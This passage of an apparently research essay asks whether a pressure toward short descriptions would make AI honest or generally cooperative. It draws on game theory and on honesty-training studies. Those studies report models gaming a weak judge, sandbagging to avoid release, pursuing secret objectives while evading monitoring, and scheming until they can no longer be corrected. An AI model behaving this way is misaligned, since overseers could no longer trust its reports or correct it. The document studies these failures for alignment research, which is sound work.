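These counterexamples are deliberately worst cases, so they show that a method could fail but not how often it would. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues has a similar limit. It shows that even perfect feedback may produce an agent that simulates its evaluator, if the training method doesn't favor any agent over others that do equally well. A method that favors short descriptions doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem leaves open whether compression would help.

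Their other theorem is harder to avoid. If the evaluator's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, then every agent that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions simulates the evaluator. A compressed model might still be honest if honesty were the shorter rule and the mistakes were too few to justify a longer one. But by Christiano's figures, honesty is the longer rule, and every mistake adds to its disadvantage.

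### Do short descriptions favour deceptive goals?

An agent might also have a goal that makes it honest only when somebody can check. If it wants something its developers wouldn't approve of, it has a reason to behave well until they can no longer correct it. Joe Carlsmith examined this possibility, which he calls scheming, in a 2023 report. One argument he considered is that almost any long-term goal would give an agent a reason to scheme, but few goals would make it value good behavior for its own sake, so there are many more possible schemers.

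In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this reasoning, arguing that it would also predict that neural networks always memorise their training data, because far more functions memorise the data than generalise from it. A common reply is that networks avoid memorising partly because researchers found ways to prevent it, and nobody has yet found a way to prevent scheming.

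As *Counting arguments in AI safety* explains, counting possible goals is informative only if nothing in training selects strongly between them. A preference for short descriptions is such a selection pressure. If each extra bit halves a goal's weight, one goal of 20 bits weighs as much as 1,024 goals of 30 bits, so the number of long, strange goals matters very little.

But compression brings a different argument for scheming. Nearly any long-term goal can motivate scheming, so a schemer can have whichever goal is shortest to describe, while an agent that values honesty needs that particular goal. The saving is probably small, perhaps ten bits or so, because a model that understands its training already has a concept of honesty, and a simpler goal shortens only the pointer to the concept. The schemer must also work out when to behave well, but it can do this by planning, which uses time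 rather than description length, so a bottleneck on parameters alone would do little to discourage scheming. The dispute is about explicitly represented goals, and a model with none could still follow any of the three rules above.

### What honesty training has shown

Researchers have trained language models to be honest in one setting and tested whether they are honest in others. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its main answer with a confession, a second output that lists the instructions it should have followed and reports whether it did. A separate reward depends only on the confession's honesty, and admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the reward for the main answer.

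OpenAI tested the model on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke cheating, false claims and scheming. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That seems to be a share of all the model's answers, including those in which it followed its instructions. If it broke them in 20% of answers, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

In a further experiment, a weak model judged both outputs. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence regardless of its length. But its confessions became more accurate, and eventually it admitted nearly every failure. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to honesty being the "path of least resistance". A judge that is bad at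 counting may miss a false number, but can easily confirm the error once the model has pointed it out.

This explanation makes honesty depend on the judge's ability to verify a confession, so it fits a model that reports what the judge will believe about as well as one that reports the truth. One reply to Barak and colleagues connects this problem to the human simulator. If an AI has done something that a person wouldn't notice, and confesses only what a person would have noticed, then "this is fine" is as hard to check as the original work. In one test, training appeared to make confessions worse. The model had read that a score above 50% would prevent its release, which gave it a reason to score badly on purpose. It often admitted giving wrong answers without giving this reason.

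The honesty in the confessions covers many kinds of misconduct, but it depends on one cue, the message that asks for a confession. The same model will deceive the judge in its answer and then admit it when asked to confess.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested whether honesty would carry over between settings that differed more. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them the model gave a wrong answer, and in all of them it said truthfully, when asked, whether its answer had been right. They then gave the model long tasks of 20 to 150 turns, each with an objective it was told to keep secret. One objective was to book a group's flights on a single expensive airline, and another was to share a user's location with an outside address.

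Before this training, the model always denied having a secret objective. Afterwards it nearly always admitted having one, and it made false confessions in at most 1% of cases where it had none, so it hadn't simply learned to say yes. It revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. This is impressive generalization from training that covered admitting mistakes and never mentioned secrets. But the model still pursued its secret objectives and evaded monitoring as often as before.

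Anthropic's alignment team compared several techniques in November 2025, according to *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*. The models came from five settings in which they asserted things they seemed to represent as false. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports that training on general examples of honesty raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%. At least a third of the dishonesty remained. Models that had learned to lie could also usually recognise their own lies when asked separately, so they evidently retained the knowledge.

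Gains like these may have little to do with honesty, because almost any further training might weaken a habit of lying. Researchers therefore also need to train the same models on ordinary conversations for comparison. Otherwise they could easily mistake a weakened habit of lying for a new disposition to be honest. Researchers including Marks and Nanda (2026) also warn that models specifically trained to lie may not resemble naturally dishonest ones. They instead tested honesty techniques on Qwen3, a family of Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects like the Tiananmen protests. The models occasionally give correct answers, which suggests that they have information their answers usually leave out.

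Evidence from inside the models is mixed too. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. Probes trained on other types of truth failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on every type worked on all of them, so the model does have some shared representation of truth. But training the models as chat assistants had partly separated sycophantic lies from other falsehoods, which were closer together in the original models. Later training can also reduce honesty even when little of the data is bad. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), making 1% of the training data misaligned lowered one small model's honesty score by 25%.

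### Merging self and other

One method resembles compression more closely because it removes a distinction from the model. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) uses pairs of prompts that are nearly the same, except that one refers to the model itself and the other to somebody else. The researchers run the model on both and measure the difference

D(A_self, A_other)

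between its internal activity in the two cases. Training reduces this difference. They trained three models, five times each, in about 65 minutes altogether, and tested them on a short scenario in which a model could deceive someone. Deceptive answers became much rarer.

The idea is that a model has to treat what it knows and what it tells others differently in order to lie. If "what I believe" and "what the evaluator will believe" had the same representation, the direct translator and the human simulator would give the same answers. But they could agree either because the model attributes its own knowledge to the evaluator or because it loses track of what it knows and the evaluator doesn't. The model would also become bad at explaining things, since a good explanation depends on knowing what the listener has missed.

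In practice the overlap is partial, and the training prompts came from only three templates. The method also constrains the model's activations, not the length of its description. A model with a high overlap between self and other could still lie whenever it detected that nobody would check, because the distinction between checked and unchecked statements is separate from the one between self and other.

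### Nobody has varied the compression

None of these honesty experiments compared a more compressed model, or a smaller update, with a less compressed one. Li and colleagues, for example, used OpenAI's training service with its default settings. The obvious experiment would be to repeat their training with adapters of rank 1 to 64, as researchers have done for insecure code, and see whether honesty generalizes more broadly with smaller adapters.

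Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, comes closest, though he studied which answers a model learns rather than whether it asserts what it represents as true. He trained models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then divided the probability a model gave the correct solution by the total probability it gave that solution and all the errors his program could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

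A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed a consistent false rule. Most of the small shortfall from 50% came from the false solutions being shorter. As the argument from description length predicts, only the random errors were at a disadvantage.

But a more direct test didn't support the explanation based on description length. Krestnikov varied the number of constants in a false rule from 1 to 64. If that explanation were right, longer rules should have been easier to reject, and the correct share should have risen. Instead it was 55.6% for the shortest rule and between 51% and 53% for the others. He concludes that compression motivated the work but that he hasn't shown it to be the mechanism.

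### Which training data would remove the exception

Scattered lies take many bits to describe, like the isolated exceptions in the ten-feature example, so a tight limit on description length would remove most of them. But an exception for answers that nobody can check takes only about 40 bits, so any limit loose enough to allow honesty itself would probably allow that exception too.

The training data has to make that exception fail, so the developers need questions that seem impossible to check but whose answers they know or will learn. For example, they might plant a flaw in the code, or a sealed record might later reveal the truth. In terms of bits, a handful of such cases would be enough, but the agents that kept heading for the cheese's usual corner show that real training is less efficient. The planted cases also mustn't share anything that gives them away. If they do, "unless nobody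 can check" may become "unless nobody can check and this doesn't look like a test", which is only slightly longer.

To remove the rule "report what the evaluator will believe", developers need correct labels for questions that the evaluator would get wrong. On Christiano's figures, this rule has an advantage of 9,000 bits over honesty. With yes-or-no questions, about 760 such labels in a million would cancel that advantage, because the rule would then need a list of 760 exceptions. Developers could get these labels from a slower process that uses more cameras, more people and help from other AI systems.

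The model could then learn to predict the slower process. Christiano puts the length of that rule at 2,000 bits, still far below 10,000, so he combines the extra labels with the scheme in which the honest output saves as many bits as it adds. Better labels reduce the number of questions on which the model would mislead people, but labels always come from some process, and a rule that predicts the process will fit them all. To rule out such a rule, developers would need a model in which what is true is shorter to specify than what the labelers will write, or a way to train on the model's representations as well as its answers.

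## Whether compression would make cooperation general

An honest answer depends on the facts and not on who is asking, but whether to cooperate with someone may reasonably depend on how they behave. A general disposition to cooperate could therefore mean cooperating with everyone or cooperating only with those who cooperate in return. These policies differ in length, so compression would not favor them equally.

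The usual model of cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) analyses a version in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Defecting therefore earns one more point whatever the other player does. But if the same two players meet repeatedly, each can make cooperation more rewarding for the other by responding to earlier moves.

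### Strategies as small machines

Rubinstein represents a strategy as a machine with a finite number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. "Always cooperate" and "always defect" need one state each. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, needs two. A strategy that responds to a defection by defecting for three rounds and then cooperating again needs four.

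Machines with at most two states can play only 26 different strategies. Picking one of the two one-state strategies takes one bit, and picking one of the other 24, which include tit-for-tat, takes about 4.6 bits. Tit-for-tat is therefore three or four bits longer than always cooperating. Always defecting is as short as always cooperating, so a preference for brevity doesn't favor either one.

### Punishment that nobody uses

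In Rubinstein's model, players care first about their average payoff over infinitely many rounds. If two machines earn the same average, players prefer the one with fewer states, counting every state whether or not the machine uses it.

If both players use tit-for-tat, they cooperate forever, and neither machine ever enters its defecting state. Either player can delete that state and avoid the penalty for it without losing any points. But the remaining machine always cooperates, so the other player can now earn 3 points a round by defecting.

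Rubinstein proves that steady mutual cooperation can't be a solution if players are free to change machines during the game. They can only defect forever or take turns, with one defecting while the other cooperates. If they alternate strictly, each averages (3 − 1)/2 = 1 point a round, half of what they would get by both cooperating. Taking turns is stable because the defecting state, which each machine needs anyway, also serves as the threat. Each machine leaves that state only when the other player cooperates, so a player who defects out of turn has to cooperate before the other machine will.

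*The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Abreu and Rubinstein, 1988) studies players who choose a machine once and keep it. Penalizing complexity still rules out many outcomes, but a machine can keep a punishing state if it uses that state at the start. For example, two machines can defect in the first round and cooperate from then on, which leaves neither with an unused state to delete.

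### From tit-for-tat to defection

van Veelen and García (2012), in *In and out of Equilibrium II*, put an explicit price k on each state and studied whole populations, in which strategies that score well become more common. A strategy's score is its average payoff minus k times its number of states.

With Rubinstein's payoffs, everyone in a population of tit-for-tat players scores 2 − 2k. A mutant that always cooperates scores 2 − k, so always-cooperators spread. When they make up a fraction x of the population and the rest play tit-for-tat, a player who always defects scores 3x − k. This exceeds 2 − k once x is above two-thirds. Defectors then take over, and everyone's score falls to −k.

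Cooperation can come back if enough tit-for-tat players appear together. When they make up a fraction p of a population of defectors, they score 2p − 2k and the defectors score −k, so tit-for-tat does better if

p > k/2.

With k = 0.01, the threshold is 0.5%, or about five players in a population of 1,000. A few chance mutations could produce five, but in a population of 100,000, mutation would have to produce about 500.

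In van Veelen and García's simulations, which used the same game with one point added to every payoff, cooperation fell as the penalty per state rose. With k = 0.1 and a game that never ended, it was close to zero. Cooperation was also lower in larger populations. Van Veelen and García explain that steps towards cooperation usually require extra states, while steps away from it often remove them. However, cooperation didn't reach 100% even without a penalty, so the penalty isn't the only obstacle.

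They also prove that if strategies are penalized at all for having more states, and the game has some chance of ending each round, any strategy that is stable even in a weak sense must begin by defecting. Such a penalty therefore makes it hard to sustain an agent that cooperates with strangers from the first move.

### Which outcomes survive

*Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1991) reached a more hopeful conclusion with a different test of stability. The test compares a rare mutant with the existing population on average payoff, including the mutant's payoff against other mutants, and uses the number of states only to break a tie. Only outcomes with the highest total payoff survive this test, even in mixed populations. In Rubinstein's version of the game, two cooperators get 4 points between them, while a cooperator and a defector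 get 2, so the surviving machines must cooperate with each other forever after an opening phase.

A population of defectors fails the test because of a mutant that cooperates in the first round and continues only if its partner cooperates too. Against a defector, the mutant loses one point in the first round, which makes no difference to an average over infinitely many rounds. Against its own kind, it earns two points a round. Binmore writes in his review of Robert Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation* that cooperation can evolve if a mutant can recognise a copy of itself.

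The result assumes that the game never ends, that no finite run of losses matters, that machines make no mistakes, and that complexity only breaks ties. *In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) applies the standard definition of evolutionary stability to the same machines and finds that only the machine that always defects is stable. The disagreement is about when complexity counts. A cooperative mutant incurs a penalty for its extra state in every match but benefits only when it meets another mutant.

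The condition p > k/2 clarifies the disagreement. The mutants always succeed if k shrinks to zero while p stays fixed, as in Binmore and Samuelson's result, and always fail if p shrinks to zero while k stays fixed, as in Volij's. Real training takes neither limit, so the outcome depends on both the pressure towards simplicity and the mix of partners.

### Exploiters keep punishment useful

The two-state strategy tat-for-tit defects until its opponent also defects, then cooperates until its opponent defects again. Two tat-for-tit players defect once and then cooperate forever, so they use both states. Binmore and Samuelson show that a population of such players can survive.

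But some other two-state machines play the same way against tat-for-tit, yet never punish anyone after the first round. Binmore and Samuelson call them toothless. A penalty for each state can't remove them, because they have no more states than tat-for-tit. If they become common, a defector can exploit them.

Schlag (1993), in *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, shows that a few exploiters can prevent this. In his example, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, while a lone defector gets 5 and the victim loses 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, and leaving out the penalty for states, tat-for-tit and its toothless imitator both get 2.97 against their own kind. Schlag adds a machine that exploits the toothless one but settles into cooperation with tat-for-tit. Against this machine, tat-for-tit gets 2.90 and the toothless one gets −0.99. Once such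 exploiters have appeared, even in tiny numbers, tat-for-tit and a limited share of imitators can resist further small invasions, provided players are patient and the penalty for states is small. If exploiters may be absent when an invasion starts, always defecting is the only pure strategy that can resist every kind of small invasion.

An agent that trains only with cooperative partners has no reason to keep its ability to punish, but a few exploitative partners can give it a reason to. Tat-for-tit is a general disposition, but most people would hardly want it in a cooperative agent. It cooperates only with those who fight back, so it defects forever against someone who always cooperates.

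Binmore expects evolution to favour such "mean" machines as long as a few exploitable players keep arriving. He cites long simulations by Probst in which tit-for-tat and similar strategies did well at first but mean machines eventually won. Those simulations had no binding limit on complexity, so compression wasn't responsible. But he also cites a theoretical result by Banks and Sundaram that penalising complexity destabilises any mixture of strategies that doesn't include a mean machine.

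### Counting to the last round

A fixed cap on the number of states can have a different effect from a penalty for each state. Suppose both players know that the game will last exactly 100 rounds. Nobody can retaliate after round 100, so both should defect in it. Cooperating in round 99 therefore can't earn a reward, so both should defect then too, and the same reasoning continues back to the first round. But a machine with too few states can't count to 100, so it can't cooperate for 99 rounds and then defect.

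*Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* proves, much more generally, that as the game gets longer, cooperation can be an equilibrium even when the caps are very large, provided that at least one player's cap grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so a cap makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Limiting a generator's size might not have this effect. A machine that counts to 100 needs about a hundred states, but they are nearly identical, and the number 100 takes only seven bits to write. So a small generator could produce the whole counter, much as one node of a HyperNEAT generator can set thousands of weights. Rubinstein himself called the number of states a naive measure of complexity. His theory applies more directly to agents that are small when they run than to large agents with short descriptions.

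### Habits that carry over

None of this theory tests whether someone who learns to cooperate in one game will cooperate in another. Peysakhovich and Rand, in *Habits of Virtue*, tested this by assigning people to one of two artificial cultures, where they played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners. In the cooperative culture, each round had a 7/8 chance of leading to another with the same partner, so a game lasted eight rounds on average. Against a partner equally likely to play tit-for-tat or always defect, tit-for-tat would earn 19.5 units a game and constant defection 10. In the other culture, the chance of another round was only 1/8 and the reward for exploiting a cooperator was higher, so even permanent retaliation couldn't make cooperation worthwhile.

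After about 50 rounds, the 96 participants in the first experiment played several anonymous one-shot games. Those from the cooperative culture were substantially more generous, even in the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to give someone who can do nothing in return. Peysakhovich and Rand found the same effect online when the recipients were strangers who had taken no part in the earlier games, so people weren't simply repaying their partners. In a second experiment, with 122 participants, people from the cooperative culture were also more willing to pay to punish someone else's selfishness.

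This is good evidence of breadth, although the new games came straight after the old ones and the first experiment had only six sessions, three for each culture. The participants had learned to cooperate where others were likely to reciprocate, then gave money to people who couldn't reciprocate, so the habit of cooperating seems to have carried over.

The effect was much weaker among people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking. This resembles Lai and Gershman's picture-and-key game, in which players drifted towards their most common response. If the cause is similar, the relevant compression is the kind that makes actions depend less on the situation, and it would spread whatever behaviour was common in training, including defection.

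Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi ran a similar test on a language model in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024). They trained it on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with moral rewards. One reward penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, while another depended on the two players' total payoff. Some of the strategies it learned carried over to other games, but those games also had two players choosing between two actions, so the change was much smaller than a move from games to negotiations. Both tit-for-tat and always cooperating avoid the penalty, so it doesn't show which kind of cooperation the model has learned.

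### One generator for a whole team

The most direct use of a compressed generator for cooperation comes from HyperNEAT. *Generative Encoding For Multiagent Learning* (D'Ambrosio and Stanley, 2008) found that an indirect encoding could produce a team whose members have different policies, and that this was beneficial. *Scalable Multiagent Learning Through Indirect Encoding Of Policy Geometry* (D'Ambrosio and Stanley, 2013) used the approach to train large teams in a predator-prey task. In some cases, the approach could add members without further learning.

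The new members can work with the old ones because the same generator produces them all. This is useful, but it isn't evidence that the team would cooperate with an unfamiliar partner. Also, predators that share a goal have no reason to defect against one another, so their main problem is coordination.

However, a shared generator would change the earlier argument about populations. Suppose training scores a generator by the total payoff of a team whose members play the prisoner's dilemma among themselves. If one member starts to defect against a teammate who always cooperates, their joint payoff falls from 4 to 2, which lowers the generator's score. Defectors therefore can't spread through the team as they could through van Veelen and García's population. If training also penalized the number of states, it would remove the unused punishment, leaving a team that always cooperates. Such a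 team would do well among its own members, but a stranger could exploit it by defecting.

### Which partners to train with

We can work out which policy compression would favour for a given mix of partners. The table below gives long-run average payoffs in Rubinstein's version of the game. The last policy, the prober, starts by defecting. It keeps defecting if its partner never retaliates or never cooperates, but if the partner cooperates first and then retaliates, the prober cooperates from then on.

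| Policy | States | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Always defect | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tat-for-tit | 2 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.67 |
| Prober | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

If every training partner plays tit-for-tat, three of these policies earn 2 points a round, and compression favours the shortest one, "cooperate with everyone". That policy is risky if the agent will later meet defectors. It may also have side effects, such as the compliance with harmful requests that Hunter and colleagues saw in their more cooperative models.

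Now suppose that 20% of partners always cooperate, 30% always defect and 50% play tit-for-tat. Always cooperating earns 1.1 points a round, and tit-for-tat earns 1.4, the most that any machine with one or two states can earn. The prober, which has three states, earns 1.6 by exploiting the partners who always cooperate. Picking out a three-state machine takes at most about 12.5 bits, so the prober is at most eight bits longer than tit-for-tat. A length limit would have to be very precise to exclude the prober but allow tit-for-tat, and training that rewards the prober in many games would easily outweigh eight extra bits.

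Removing unconditional cooperators from training solves this problem. The prober then earns no more than tit-for-tat, so compression favours tit-for-tat, which is shorter. If the trained agent later meets an unconditional cooperator, it will cooperate too, although training never covered that case. Here compression does produce the generality people hope for, because exploiting such a partner takes a longer policy, and training never rewarded the extra length.

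The mix still needs some partners who cooperate at first and defect later. Without them, another two-state machine does as well as tit-for-tat. It waits for its partner to cooperate once, then cooperates forever, so any partner can exploit it after cooperating once.

Developers may be unable to exclude trusting partners from training, since many of the people an AI deals with will be trusting. They could instead reward the two players' combined payoff, as in one of Tennant and colleagues' experiments. Exploiting a partner who always cooperates would then earn 2 points a round, while cooperating would earn 4, so the prober would lose its advantage. But this reward doesn't teach an agent to protect itself. Against a partner who always defects, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 0, so the agent would learn to cooperate with everyone, and compression would favor the same policy.
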